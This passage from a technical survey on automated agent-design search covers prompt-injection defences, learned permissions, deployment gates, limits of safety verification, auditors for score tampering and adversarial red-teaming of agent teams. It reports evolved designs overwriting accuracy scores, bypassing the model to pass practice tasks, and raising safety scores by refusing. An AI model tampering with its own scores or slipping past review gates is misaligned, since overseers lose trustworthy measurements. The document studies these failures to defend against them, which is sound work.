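In both comparisons, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as Progent and stopped more attacks. The table gives completion rates, so calculating how much each system lost requires knowing how an unprotected agent would have done. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' own AgentDojo runs, GPT-4.1 without CaMeL completed 75.3% of the tasks. Against that baseline, Progent in *Kairos* lost nothing and CaMeL lost roughly 35 percentage points, but the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

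AgentDojo may also understate how much such defences reduce task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on more changeable tasks, where every defended agent that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. A design search might recover some of the lost performance by finding designs that work well within the limits, but none of these experiments included one.

### Permissions learned from use

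Writing permissions by hand is slow, so some systems learn them from records of what agents do. *AgentGuardian* (2026) works out from past runs which tools may follow one another and which inputs each tool may receive. Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, learns which of 17 tools to offer for each type of task. Its training maximises

$$R = U - 0.3\,C - 5\,P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the share of offered tools that it doesn't use, and $P$ is the number of calls that a safety filter blocks.

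In a test on 100 tasks, agents had 13 tools on average without AgentWarden, 5.8 with its hand-written rules and 4.5 with its learned policy. On AgentDojo, AgentWarden lowered the task completion rate from 90.7% to 89.7% and the attack success rate from 90.3% to 88.9%. An attacker can often do harm with tools that the task requires, so a shorter list of tools gives little protection by itself.

Learned permissions can drift along with the system they are supposed to limit. Suppose the shop resets the refund limit every week to 10% above the largest refund of the week before, to avoid blocking normal cases. If the agent keeps using the full limit, a limit of 100 dollars grows to $100 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 259$ dollars after ten weeks. The risk is greater in a design search, because any candidate that uses a new permission and scores well also adds evidence that the permission is normal.

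The objection is sound for any method that can add permissions. A method that can only remove them can't gradually add permissions, but it can remove too many. Both versions of AgentWarden's trained policy offered a single tool, `memory_search`, for every type of task. The simulation used for training assumed that agents use a fixed share of whatever tools they get, so hiding useful tools seemed to do no harm. AgentWarden now detects this failure and returns to the hand-written rules, which makes it unclear how much the learned policy contributed to the AgentDojo result.

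AgentWarden also applies hard limits after the learned policy chooses. For example, it never offers the tool that starts new agents, whatever the policy predicts. The refund shop can do the same by letting a learned policy $L$ choose only within the ceiling $K$, so the agent gets $L \cap K$. In the weekly example, a ceiling of 100 dollars would stop the increase at once. Sidik and Rokach did not test learned permissions on an agent whose design keeps changing, so the shop should train the policy only on cases handled by approved designs and keep it fixed during a search.

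## Deciding which designs go into use

A refund search might test 500 candidates and give two of them to real customers. Someone or something must decide whether the designer may build on each candidate. A few candidates also need a later decision about whether they should replace the agent that pays real refunds. *MOAE* (2026), which presents a method for improving an agent's answers one request at a time, separates the search for candidates from the choice of what to deploy. The shop should do the same, because the two decisions need different standards.

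A search can keep weak designs, because a later design may combine their best parts, as in Hu and colleagues' visual puzzles. But it should discard designs that tamper with their scores, since later designs inherit the tampering. The risk is greater when a candidate can become the next designer. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark that each agent must pass before becoming the designer.

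| | Keeping a candidate for further search | Putting a design into use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | It passes the static check, stays within its permitted access, shows no sign of tampering and has a score from the protected grader | All of this, plus hidden cases, safety tests and a review of every difference from the design now in use |
| Who decides | A program with fixed rules, and a person for the candidates it flags | A named person who is responsible for refunds and did not run the search |
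| How to reverse it | Remove the candidate, then remove or retest everything descended from it | Switch back to the last approved design and correct any wrong refunds |

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also recommends reviewing evolved code before use, even though its search already scans test runs for cheating and accepts only edits to the harness.

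AI companies face a similar choice with new models. In November 2026, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, staff use and release. It relies mainly on containment during research, tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely during staff use, and adds protection against misuse for release. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of its Astra model before wider use inside the company. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document safety before they even continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. The refund shop can copy the staff-use stage by having the new agent propose refunds for an employee to check and send.

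### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 unsafe changes gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies whether any gate can avoid this problem over an endless series of changes. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts change number $n$ if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

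$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first condition leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. A constant error rate of 1% fails this condition because the sum of the error rates grows without limit. A rate of $0.01/n^2$ meets it because the sum is about 0.016, which limits the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change to at most about 1.6%. The second condition rules out a gate that grows so strict it eventually stops accepting anything.

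Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict for a gate that classifies changes by measured features, if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Such a gate satisfies

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A stricter gate therefore also accepts fewer safe changes. If $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p>1$, and the overlap meets a technical condition, then $\beta$ can be large enough that $p\beta>1$. The sum of $n^{-p\beta}$ is then finite, and so is the expected number of safe changes that the gate accepts.

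Scrivens calculates the best possible result for a limited number of changes $N$. In the main example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The gate may accept an average of one unsafe change in $N$. The table compares how many safe changes out of $N$ it can accept with how many a gate can accept if it can prove half of them safe.

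| Number of changes | Best possible classifier | Gate that proves safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

By the same formula, the classifier would accept about 15 of 500 safe changes.

A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe has $\delta_n=0$, so its errors don't accumulate. Scrivens gives the example of a controller known to stay at least a distance $m$ from every obstacle. If a change of size 1 to its parameters can shift its path by at most $L$, then any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. This gate can accept changes forever, but the parameters of every accepted version stay within $m/L$ of the original's, so unlimited acceptances don't guarantee unlimited improvement unless someone periodically verifies a new starting point.

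### Whether the limit applies to agent designs

The theorem concerns continuous changes to numbers, such as a model's weights, while a harness search changes text and code. Scrivens notes that the result may not hold for a discrete set of changes, or when developers restrict changes to a verified space before the changes reach the gate. The main proof also assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays the same, but a designer learns from earlier rounds, which may change the mix. If $\delta_n$ shrinks very slowly, for example as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, a classifier may meet both conditions, although the limits for a fixed number of changes still apply. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for a run of up to about 100 changes.

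The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a refund search must fail. But the 99.3% calculation requires only a constant error rate and independent mistakes. Real mistakes are likely to cluster, because a gate that misses one kind of fault will probably miss it again.

This is a strong reason for the refund shop to check the approval rule by proof. A correct path check never accepts a graph with an unapproved path to payment, however many candidates it examines. For properties that only tests can measure, the shop can run the final gate less often. If a gate wrongly passes 1% of unsafe designs and five unsafe designs reach it, the chance that at least one passes is about 4.9%. The actual risk may be higher, because the search that picks those five may favour designs that exploit weaknesses in the tests. The final gate should therefore use the cases set aside for the end of the search.

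### Writing the acceptance tests in advance

If a team chooses its acceptance tests after seeing a promising design, it may choose tests that the design happens to pass. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires developers to write the tests for a new capability before they build it. A program must be able to run the tests and return a pass or fail. Every change must also pass all the earlier tests, and a small set of permanent rules applies to every release.

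For the refund agent, the shop could write down these requirements before the search starts:

- No path leads to a payment above 100 dollars without approval.
- The design resolves more of the hidden cases correctly than the current one.
- It pays nothing in 100 cases where the customer has no valid claim.
- It pays the right amount in at least 95 of 100 simple, valid cases.
- It uses no tool or data that the current design doesn't use.

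The fourth requirement prevents a design from passing the third by refusing everyone. The shop has to repeat the safety tests for every new design, even if the model stays the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model.

Soni also tests the checker by giving it deliberately broken models that it has to reject. In one, an action can bypass the approval system, and the checker finds the shortest route to the violation, which is four steps long. The refund shop could keep a few faulty designs for this purpose, including one without the approval step.

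Soni's gate for self-improvement accepts a candidate only if it increases independently checked correctness. In one experiment, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that raised only reported confidence and another that lowered accuracy. The permanent rules held through six further releases. However, Soni wrote the system, the rules and the tests, and the formal checks cover simplified models with at most 291 states. The results are evidence that the method is workable, but not that it will catch faults Soni didn't think of.

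Soni allows changes to the system's own policy to be accepted automatically only if they make the policy stricter. A program determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, and a person has to approve any loosening. This is a sensible default, but a stricter policy isn't always better. Lowering the refund agent's approval limit from 100 to 20 dollars would count as tightening, but it could send staff more requests than they can handle. The shop should review changes that add a lot of work for people, even if they make the policy stricter.

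### Holding unusually large gains for review

Soni's system also closes any policy proposal whose measured effect doesn't match the prediction. A design search could hardly apply this rule to every task, because the designer in Lin and colleagues' experiment foresaw only about 11% of the tasks that got worse. The shop could instead hold a candidate for review when its score rises far more than usual. An accuracy score overwritten to 1.0 would trigger this check, as would the 503-line program that solved every practice task without calling the model.

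The threshold has to allow for chance. If two designs each resolve about 80% of cases and the shop tests them on separate sets of 100, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 5.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

A threshold of 5 points would hold many ordinary candidates for review, so 12 points, about two standard errors, might be a reasonable starting value. The reviewer can run a held candidate on new cases and undo parts of the change to find out which part caused the gain. Some large gains will be genuine, so the rule should delay a candidate without rejecting it.

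The rule misses tampering that adds only two points at a time, so the shop should also apply it to the total gain since the last review. Ten such changes would bring that total to 20 points.

### How much people can review

Suppose a search produces 1,000 changes and 5% of them contain tampering. An automated auditor finds 75% of the tampered changes and wrongly flags 6.3% of the others, roughly the rates that GPT 5.6 Luna achieved on planted edits. It flags about 97 changes, 37 of which contain tampering, and misses the other 13 tampered changes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each flagged change needs about 24 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000.

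The choice of auditor greatly affects the workload. The table applies the error rates Wang and colleagues measured in their tampering audit to the same 1,000 changes.

| Auditor | Flagged | Of these, tampered | Missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 12 | 38 | 4 hours |
| Grok 4.6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 hours |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 97 | 37 | 13 | 24 hours |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 132 | 43 | 7 | 33 hours |
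| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 813 | 42 | 8 | 203 hours |

The trained Qwen model finds almost as much tampering as Sol, but it flags so many harmless changes that using it would save people little time. These estimates are rough, because real tampering may be easier or harder to find than planted edits. They also depend on the share of changes that contain tampering. If that share were 1%, Luna would flag about 70 changes, and only seven or eight would contain tampering. A reviewer who gets false alarms nine times out of ten may start approving changes without reading them closely.

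Checking a random sample of the unflagged changes helps the shop estimate how much tampering the auditor misses. In the 5% example, about 1.4% of the unflagged changes contain tampering, so reading 50 of them gives the shop an even chance of finding at least one tampered change.

The shop can also save time by concentrating on the designs it might use. If a finalist descends from 15 changes, a reviewer can read all of them in under four hours, including those the auditor passed. The reviewer should then compare the finished design with the one now in use. When the review queue gets too long, candidates should wait and the search should slow down. If the shop instead approves any design left unreviewed for a day, a bad design can be approved because the search produced more candidates than reviewers could read.

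### What is known about reviewing AI-written code

These estimates assume that a reviewer recognises tampering once the auditor flags it, which may be optimistic. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could come from closer reading or from code that is harder to understand, and the number of rounds doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

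The study also gives some reason not to leave the review to another AI agent. Developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human suggestions did. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned code improvements or defects, while people also asked questions to understand the code and shared knowledge.

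No one seems to have directly measured how well people review agent designs, or how much a typed graph helps them. A graph should at least give them less to read. Suppose a candidate adds a `check_history` step before `decide` and rewrites one prompt. The checker can confirm that every payment still goes through approval, and a comparison tool can highlight the new step, its two arrows and the changed sentences. The reviewer can then focus on whether the new prompt treats customers fairly and whether the agent should use their history at all. If the design were written in full code, the reviewer would also have to look for other routes to `issue_refund`.

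Small edits also give reviewers less to read, but neither a graph nor a short edit makes a prompt's meaning obvious. Reviewers may read the prompt less carefully when they see that every automatic check has passed. The shop can test its reviewers, as it tests its checker, by occasionally adding a known fault to a practice review and recording whether they find it.

### Safety as part of the score

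The search could also reward safety directly, so that fewer unsafe designs reach the reviewers. The simplest way is to add a safety score to the quality score, but then a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. For example, if a careful refund agent scores 3.6 for quality and 4.6 for safety, and a careless one scores 4.6 and 3.8, the careless agent wins by 8.4 to 8.2. *Harmony Harness* (2026) objects that, with a weighted sum, the search gives up security whenever an equal gain in function is easier to get.

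*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) avoids fixing this exchange rate during the search. It scores each design separately for capability and safety, groups similar designs, and keeps the Pareto front of each group. A design is on the front if no other design in its group is better on one score and at least as good on the other. The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then modifies or combines designs from these fronts. Each run started with seven hand-made designs and produced ten new ones in each of 20 generations. To measure safety, a model judged the answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

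Rosser and Foerster report that the designs they chose, one from each run, scored on average 79.4% higher on safety than the safest hand-made design, which scored 40.8%.

| Task | Best hand-made task score | Chosen design's task score | Chosen design's safety score | Chosen design's helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
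| Graduate-level science | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The average combines very different gains of about 111%, 107% and 21%. In the reading task, the chosen design scored 16 points below the best hand-made one, although Rosser and Foerster describe capability as stable or better. In general knowledge, the chosen design scored 76.0 for helpfulness, while the hand-made designs scored at least 85.2. Only the science run improved safety without an obvious loss elsewhere, and its safety gain was the smallest.

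One science design reached 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that designs could raise their safety score by refusing to answer, and they excluded such designs from selection. The search in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) deals with this problem earlier by considering only harnesses that first meet a task performance requirement.

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search with the safety score reversed, so that harmful answers earned points. After ten generations, the most harmful design scored 81.6%, compared with 76.8% for the worst hand-made one. They conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence. When their search ignored safety, safety scores improved slightly, but in Shao and colleagues' AFlow experiment, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. A team that searches for capability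 alone therefore can't assume that safety will stay the same.

### Searching against an opponent

A fixed set of harmful prompts contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, add an opponent that looks for new ones. The designer proposes a team of agents with a set of tools and rules about who may communicate with whom. The opponent then takes over one agent by rewriting its instructions, and tries 25 attacks. The designer receives the five most damaging ones and changes the design. The search maximises

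$$q(\text{normal run}) + \eta\, s(\text{run under attack})$$

where $q$ is quality, $s$ is safety and $\eta$ is the weight of safety, set to 1. Model judges rated both on a scale from 1 to 5.

The attacks worked against ordinary defences. They lowered the safety score of a travel-planning system with restricted tools from 4.89 in normal runs to 1.66, while the design that MaMa found scored 3.81 under attack. Nöther and colleagues then tested whether an opponent could make a chosen agent perform a specific harmful action.

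| Setting | Restricted and filtered tools | Guardian agents that can stop a run | MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Personal assistant | 39.5% | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Financial articles | 9.0% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Writing code | 46.7% | 44.8% | 24.8% |

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. MaMa's designs often required one agent to request an action, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. They were close in quality to designs from a search without an opponent.

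Preparing for a stronger opponent reduced quality more. When the opponent could take over three agents during the search, the personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Nöther and colleagues describe the resulting systems as safer, but their figures are mixed, and the code-writing system's safety fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

In the best designs, between 5% and 25% of these attacks still succeeded. That rate might be acceptable if the attacks cause rude messages, but not if they cause payments without the required approval. In MaMa, the opponent can rewrite agents but not tools, so a payment tool that requests approval itself would still do so after an attack. The shop should therefore make the payment rule a hard constraint, and use an opponent to look for problems that no program can define exactly, such as agents that customers can persuade to pay invalid claims under 100 dollars.

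A minimum test score isn't a hard constraint, because a design can reach it by luck. Suppose the shop requires at least 95 correct answers on 100 safety cases. A design that answers 92% correctly in the long run would still pass about 18% of the time, and if the search submits 20 such designs, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Retesting the winner on new cases would catch most of these lucky passes. But if safety is checked only at the end, the search may produce nothing that passes. *Harmony Harness* finds that a search has to reward safety and function together while it runs, because adding safety afterwards doesn't work.

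### Introducing a design and taking it back

Once a design has passed the gate, the shop can first have employees check every refund it proposes, and might then let it handle 10% of refunds on its own. If the shop pays 200 refunds a day, the design would handle 280 alone in two weeks. A fault that affects one refund in 200 would have about a 75% chance of appearing during those two weeks. Much rarer faults would probably not appear, so a trial without faults doesn't prove that the design is safe.

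The shop should decide in advance what ends the trial. It should switch the agent back at once after a single large refund without approval, while a rise in complaints might call for a review first. Any employee on duty should be able to switch the agent back, but only the named decision-maker should be able to put a new design into use.

Switching back to an earlier design has to be quick. Soni requires the system to be able to undo any accepted self-improvement in a single step, and reports that it restores earlier baselines in under a second. The shop would have to store the complete earlier version of the refund agent, including its prompts, operators, model version and permissions. If it restored the old harness but left the new permissions in place, the old design would run with access that nobody had approved for it. The shop should also practise the switch before each release, since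 a change to the order database may have broken the old design.

Restoring the old design doesn't recover money or unsend messages. Each refund record should include the fingerprint of the design that paid it, so that the shop can find the affected customers. The shop should also delete any notes the faulty design saved in memory, or the restored agent may act on them. In the search archive, the shop should block the faulty design and retest its descendants before the designer builds on them again.

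## How much performance the restrictions cost

A restriction can lower an agent's score by excluding the best designs, or raise it by leaving the designer fewer bad ones to try. Let $S_F^*$ and $S_R^*$ be the scores of the best designs in a full-code space and in a restricted one. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the amounts by which each search falls short of the best design in its space. An experiment measures the difference between the designs that the two searches actually find:

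$$S_F - S_R = (S_F^* - S_R^*) - (g_F - g_R)$$

Full code can express every design in the restricted space, so the first bracket is never negative. The second bracket depends on the designer, the search method and the budget. If a restricted search finds a better design than a full-code search does, the full-code search could have written that design but missed it. A team with a fixed budget cares about the whole difference, which can favour the restricted search.

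### AFlow, MermaidFlow and Meta Agent Search

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow, which gives its designer ready-made operators, with Meta Agent Search (ADAS), whose designer works in full code. Across six mathematics, programming and reading benchmarks, AFlow averaged 80.3 and ADAS averaged 67.2.

The two systems also search differently. AFlow searches a tree of workflows, while ADAS keeps its past designs in a single list. Zhang and colleagues blame this simpler search for ADAS's low score. AFlow's search space isn't a good example of a narrow one either, because its designer connects the operators with Python.

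Removing AFlow's operators comes closer to changing only the search space. Without them, AFlow still solved 93.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. But scores on GSM8K differ little between designs. In *HierFlow*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods on it with GPT-4o mini. A plain call to the model solved 87.4% of the problems, and the best method solved 92.7%.

*MermaidFlow* (2025), which searches typed graphs, averaged 80.75 on four benchmarks, compared with 78.67 for AFlow and 73.69 for ADAS. It also uses an evolutionary search and sends faulty graphs back for repair, and either could explain its two-point lead over AFlow.

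Later reruns suggest that ADAS searched badly. On Li and colleagues' five benchmarks, AFlow averaged 76.96, ADAS 69.71 and a plain model call 72.17. A plain call can be written in a few lines of Python, so the full-code space contained a better design than the one ADAS found.

Operators don't guarantee a good search either. In *RA-MoWE*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted AFlow and ADAS for 300 hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a plain call scored 56.9%, AFlow 53.8% and ADAS 24.9%. Their version of AFlow had only two operators and five rounds of search. Their earlier figure for ADAS was 40.8%, before they corrected for an overloaded processor that had distorted the candidates' scores.

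### Three widths of design space in one study

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared design spaces of all three widths. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both designed the agents and served as the model inside them. Each search ran for ten rounds, with 15 practice tasks per round. The agents handled customer returns (τ-Bench), did household tasks (ALFWorld), crafted items in a game (TextCraft), shopped online (WebShop) and carried out science experiments (ScienceWorld).

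The text-only method, SkillOpt, edits a document of written instructions. The predefined components come from Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering. The three methods that write full code are HyperAgents, Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, and Jiang and colleagues' own system, ADIAS.

| Method | Design space | Returns | Household | Crafting | Shopping | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
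| SkillOpt | Text only | 12.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Hand-built agent | No search | 75.0 | 70.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Predefined components | 56.2 | 78.4 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 42.6 | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | Full code | 43.8 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 40.0 |
| HyperAgents | Full code | 59.4 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | Full code | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
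| *Number of test tasks* | | 32 | 134 | 100 | 50 | 102 | |

The text-only score of 20.4 probably reflects the starting agent more than the limits of text-only search. Household tasks require the agent to remember what it has already done, and SkillOpt couldn't add a memory to a harness that lacked one. A team that already has a good harness wouldn't face this problem if it let the search edit only the prompts.

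How much using predefined components lowers performance, if at all, depends on which full-code method is used for comparison. On average, the components score 24.5 points lower than ADIAS and 8.7 lower than HyperAgents, but 13.9 higher than Meta-Harness. The averages of these three full-code methods differ by up to 38 points, even though all three have the same freedom to change the agent.

These components also don't form a verifiable design space, because they include tool code and middleware, which the designer writes in a general programming language. The study therefore doesn't measure how much performance a search would lose if it were restricted to typed graphs with fixed operators.

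### How far the small test sets can be trusted

The returns benchmark is closest to the refund agent, but it has only 32 test conversations, so each one is worth about three points. The components succeeded in 18 and HyperAgents in 19. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same two agents again, they succeeded in 12 and 14. For two agents that each succeed about 58% of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about

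$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{32}} \approx 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

if their results are independent.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the returns benchmark with four models. The components averaged 67.95% and HyperAgents 67.98%. Both figures correspond to 87 successes in 128 conversations, so the difference comes from rounding.

Two larger experiments give clearer results. One covers all of τ-Bench's retail requests, with 115 test tasks and two runs of each finished agent. The other repeats the whole search three times on the household tasks, and its margins are standard deviations across those searches.

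| Method | Design space | All retail requests | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built agent | No search | 67.8 | Not repeated |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Predefined components | 66.1 | 81.1 ± 2.4 |
| Meta-Harness | Full code | 58.1 | 54.7 ± 19.2 |
| HyperAgents | Full code | 61.3 | 71.6 ± 3.3 |
| ADIAS | Full code | 80.4 | 93.3 ± 1.3 |

In both cases, searching over predefined components worked better than two of the three full-code methods but clearly worse than ADIAS. The hand-built agent also handled retail requests better than the agents from every search except ADIAS, so a shop should compare any search with its engineers' own agent before paying for a less restricted one.

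### Why ADIAS's lead is not the cost of a restriction

ADIAS differs from the other methods in more than its design space. It keeps a list of recurring faults, with the evidence for each, the repairs it has tried and whether they worked. It uses this list to choose the next fault to repair and the earlier design to build on. Before the search starts, it also looks on the web for public information about the benchmark's rules and common mistakes. Jiang and colleagues excluded test answers and solutions to specific tasks from this step.

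They then removed or replaced parts of ADIAS while leaving its full-code space unchanged. The table gives averages over the returns, household and crafting benchmarks.

| Search | Average |
|---|---|
| ADIAS | 88.8 |
| ADIAS, always building on the best design so far | 73.8 |
| ADIAS without the web search | 72.9 |
| HyperAgents | 68.3 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, with predefined components | 56.5 |
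| ADIAS, always building on the latest design | 54.5 |
| ADIAS with a raw archive instead of the list of faults | 52.7 |

Changing only the search method can lower ADIAS's score by 36 points, enough to put it below the predefined components. The web search accounts for about half of ADIAS's lead over the predefined components. On household tasks, ADIAS without the web search scored 82.8, close to the components' average of 81.1 over three searches.

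ADIAS's designer also used more tokens, the units of text that models read and write. On the returns benchmark, it used 8.1 million, compared with 4.4 million for the components. Extra tokens alone don't explain the lead, because the version that always built on the latest design used twice as many tokens as ADIAS on household tasks and scored only 41.0.

A search can miss a simple improvement even when it could make it. In the crafting game, the agent kept writing "get quartz" when the game required "get 1 quartz". ADIAS found the fault and corrected the commands in code. The version with the raw archive could write the same code but never identified the fault. A designer limited to Lin and colleagues' components could probably also have corrected the commands, in the middleware.

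Jiang and colleagues argue that full code raises the best achievable score but makes good designs harder to find. This is plausible, but they support it with HyperAgents' result on household tasks, where the components scored higher. The crafting game fits the argument better, because HyperAgents scored 76 there and the components scored 35.

### Nearly free editing from a 49-line harness

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (September 2026) gives some idea of what designers do with very few limits. Each model started with a 49-line harness, ran practice tasks with it, then used the harness to rewrite its own code. The model could change any file. The main limit was a cap on new lines, which fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The practice tasks covered command-line work, app use, document research, banking conversations and software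 repair.

The table gives average scores on new tasks from the same five benchmarks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved score is the average of three separate searches.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Codex or Claude Code | Change from the start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | 58.88 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 60.64 | 59.56 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
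| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | 54.33 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | 54.77 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The two stronger models gained about five points and matched the hand-built harnesses. The study didn't include a restricted search for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of those points a restriction would have eliminated.

Within two rounds, all four models had added time limits for commands, a way to shorten long outputs and a way to shorten the conversation history. Shortening outputs made a large difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark outside the practice set. GPT-5.6 Sol's starting harness scored 34 there because large search results overflowed the model's input, while its evolved harness scored 90. On the other four benchmarks outside the practice set, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

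An engineer preparing operators for a restricted search would probably have included time limits and shorter outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol also invented a less obvious step, which clears the conversation before the model checks its finished work. A fixed list could easily have left this step out. The instructions suggested skills, memory and subagents, but none of the models built them, so greater freedom didn't lead to very different designs.

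GPT-5.6 Luna's decline came mainly from the way it shortened the history. Its code could delete a user's request, after which the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna misread the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the remaining history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The search accepted every version that ran, without comparing its score with the previous version's. The decline is therefore evidence against free editing without an acceptance test. A tested operator that never deletes a user's messages would have prevented the decline, and checking each version's score before accepting it might have too.

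The cap on new lines was itself a restriction. It was added after harnesses in early, uncapped searches accumulated rules that each fitted only one task. In one such search, the code grew to 1,210 lines in five rounds. But those searches also used a higher reasoning setting, so they don't show how much the cap helped.

### Restricting part of the search

Li and colleagues tested their system, HierFlow, with parts removed. HierFlow builds a new workflow for each question by planning a graph of subtasks, then searching for code to solve them. If the code fails, it can revise the graph. The table gives results on 486 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. A plain model call solves 47.3% of these problems.

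| Version | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search only, with one attempt per subtask | 48.77% | $0.006 |
| Code search with the first graph kept fixed | 50.62% | $0.013 |
| Code search without a graph | 51.23% | $0.036 |
| Full HierFlow | 53.70% | $0.020 |
| Code search for every subtask | 55.14% | $0.027 |

Code search alone solved about 12 more problems than graph search alone, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, but cost six times as much. Combining the two, with a graph dividing the problem for the code search, gave better results than code search alone and cost 44% less.

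The test compared versions with different budgets, using one benchmark and one 2024 model. Li and colleagues also warn that the advantage may shrink when subtasks depend heavily on one another. Most of a refund agent's steps lead to a single decision, so a graph might help it less. HierFlow also still writes code, and it creates a new workflow for every question, so a person can't review them all in advance.

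Cheng and colleagues came closer to changing only the design space. They first ran eight systems that used AFlow's search with two operators, one that calls a model and one that chooses among answers. They then added AFlow's Programmer operator and repeated the searches with the same limits. Scores changed by between −3.3 and +2.8 percentage points, with an average of +0.4.

That is a small gain for an operator that can run any Python. Cheng and colleagues warn that each new search also takes a different path, so the experiment can't isolate the operator's effect. For another difference of 2 points on the same 300 questions, they give an interval from −1.5 to 5.6 points. The experiment also started from AFlow's space, which was already fairly wide.

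### Whether restrictions hold back strong designers

Restrictions may help a weak designer by preventing mistakes but hold back a strong one by ruling out ideas it could have used well. If so, a restriction that doesn't reduce performance today could reduce it with the next model.

The restrictions seem to cost more performance when the model designing the agent is stronger. The best evidence comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, where the two stronger models gained from nearly free editing and the weakest did damage. The paper also cites Xue and Yang (2026), who found that a sufficiently strong designer does better when it organises the search itself than when it follows a fixed procedure. The change in results over time also fits, since AFlow beat full-code search with older models, but the best result in the 2026 comparison came from full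 code.

None of this shows that the performance loss from the restrictions themselves grows. The strong models in the September study might have gained just as much in a restricted space. Xue and Yang's finding is about the search procedure, and a designer can organise its own search even when it is restricted to writing typed graphs. The 2026 winner also had a much better search method than ADAS.

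The four-model comparison by Jiang and colleagues is a small direct test. HyperAgents beat the predefined components by one conversation with two of the models and lost by one with the other two. With 32 conversations per model, the test could detect only a very large effect.

The loss in performance also depends on which designs a restriction excludes. Merging `authorize` and `issue_refund` into one operator removes about half of the possible refund chains. The excluded chains all either issue a refund without approval or ask for approval without issuing the refund immediately afterwards, and a strong designer has little use for either. A ban on loops or new tools is more likely to exclude useful designs. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison whenever the designer changes, and to relax limits on style or structure before those that protect payments.

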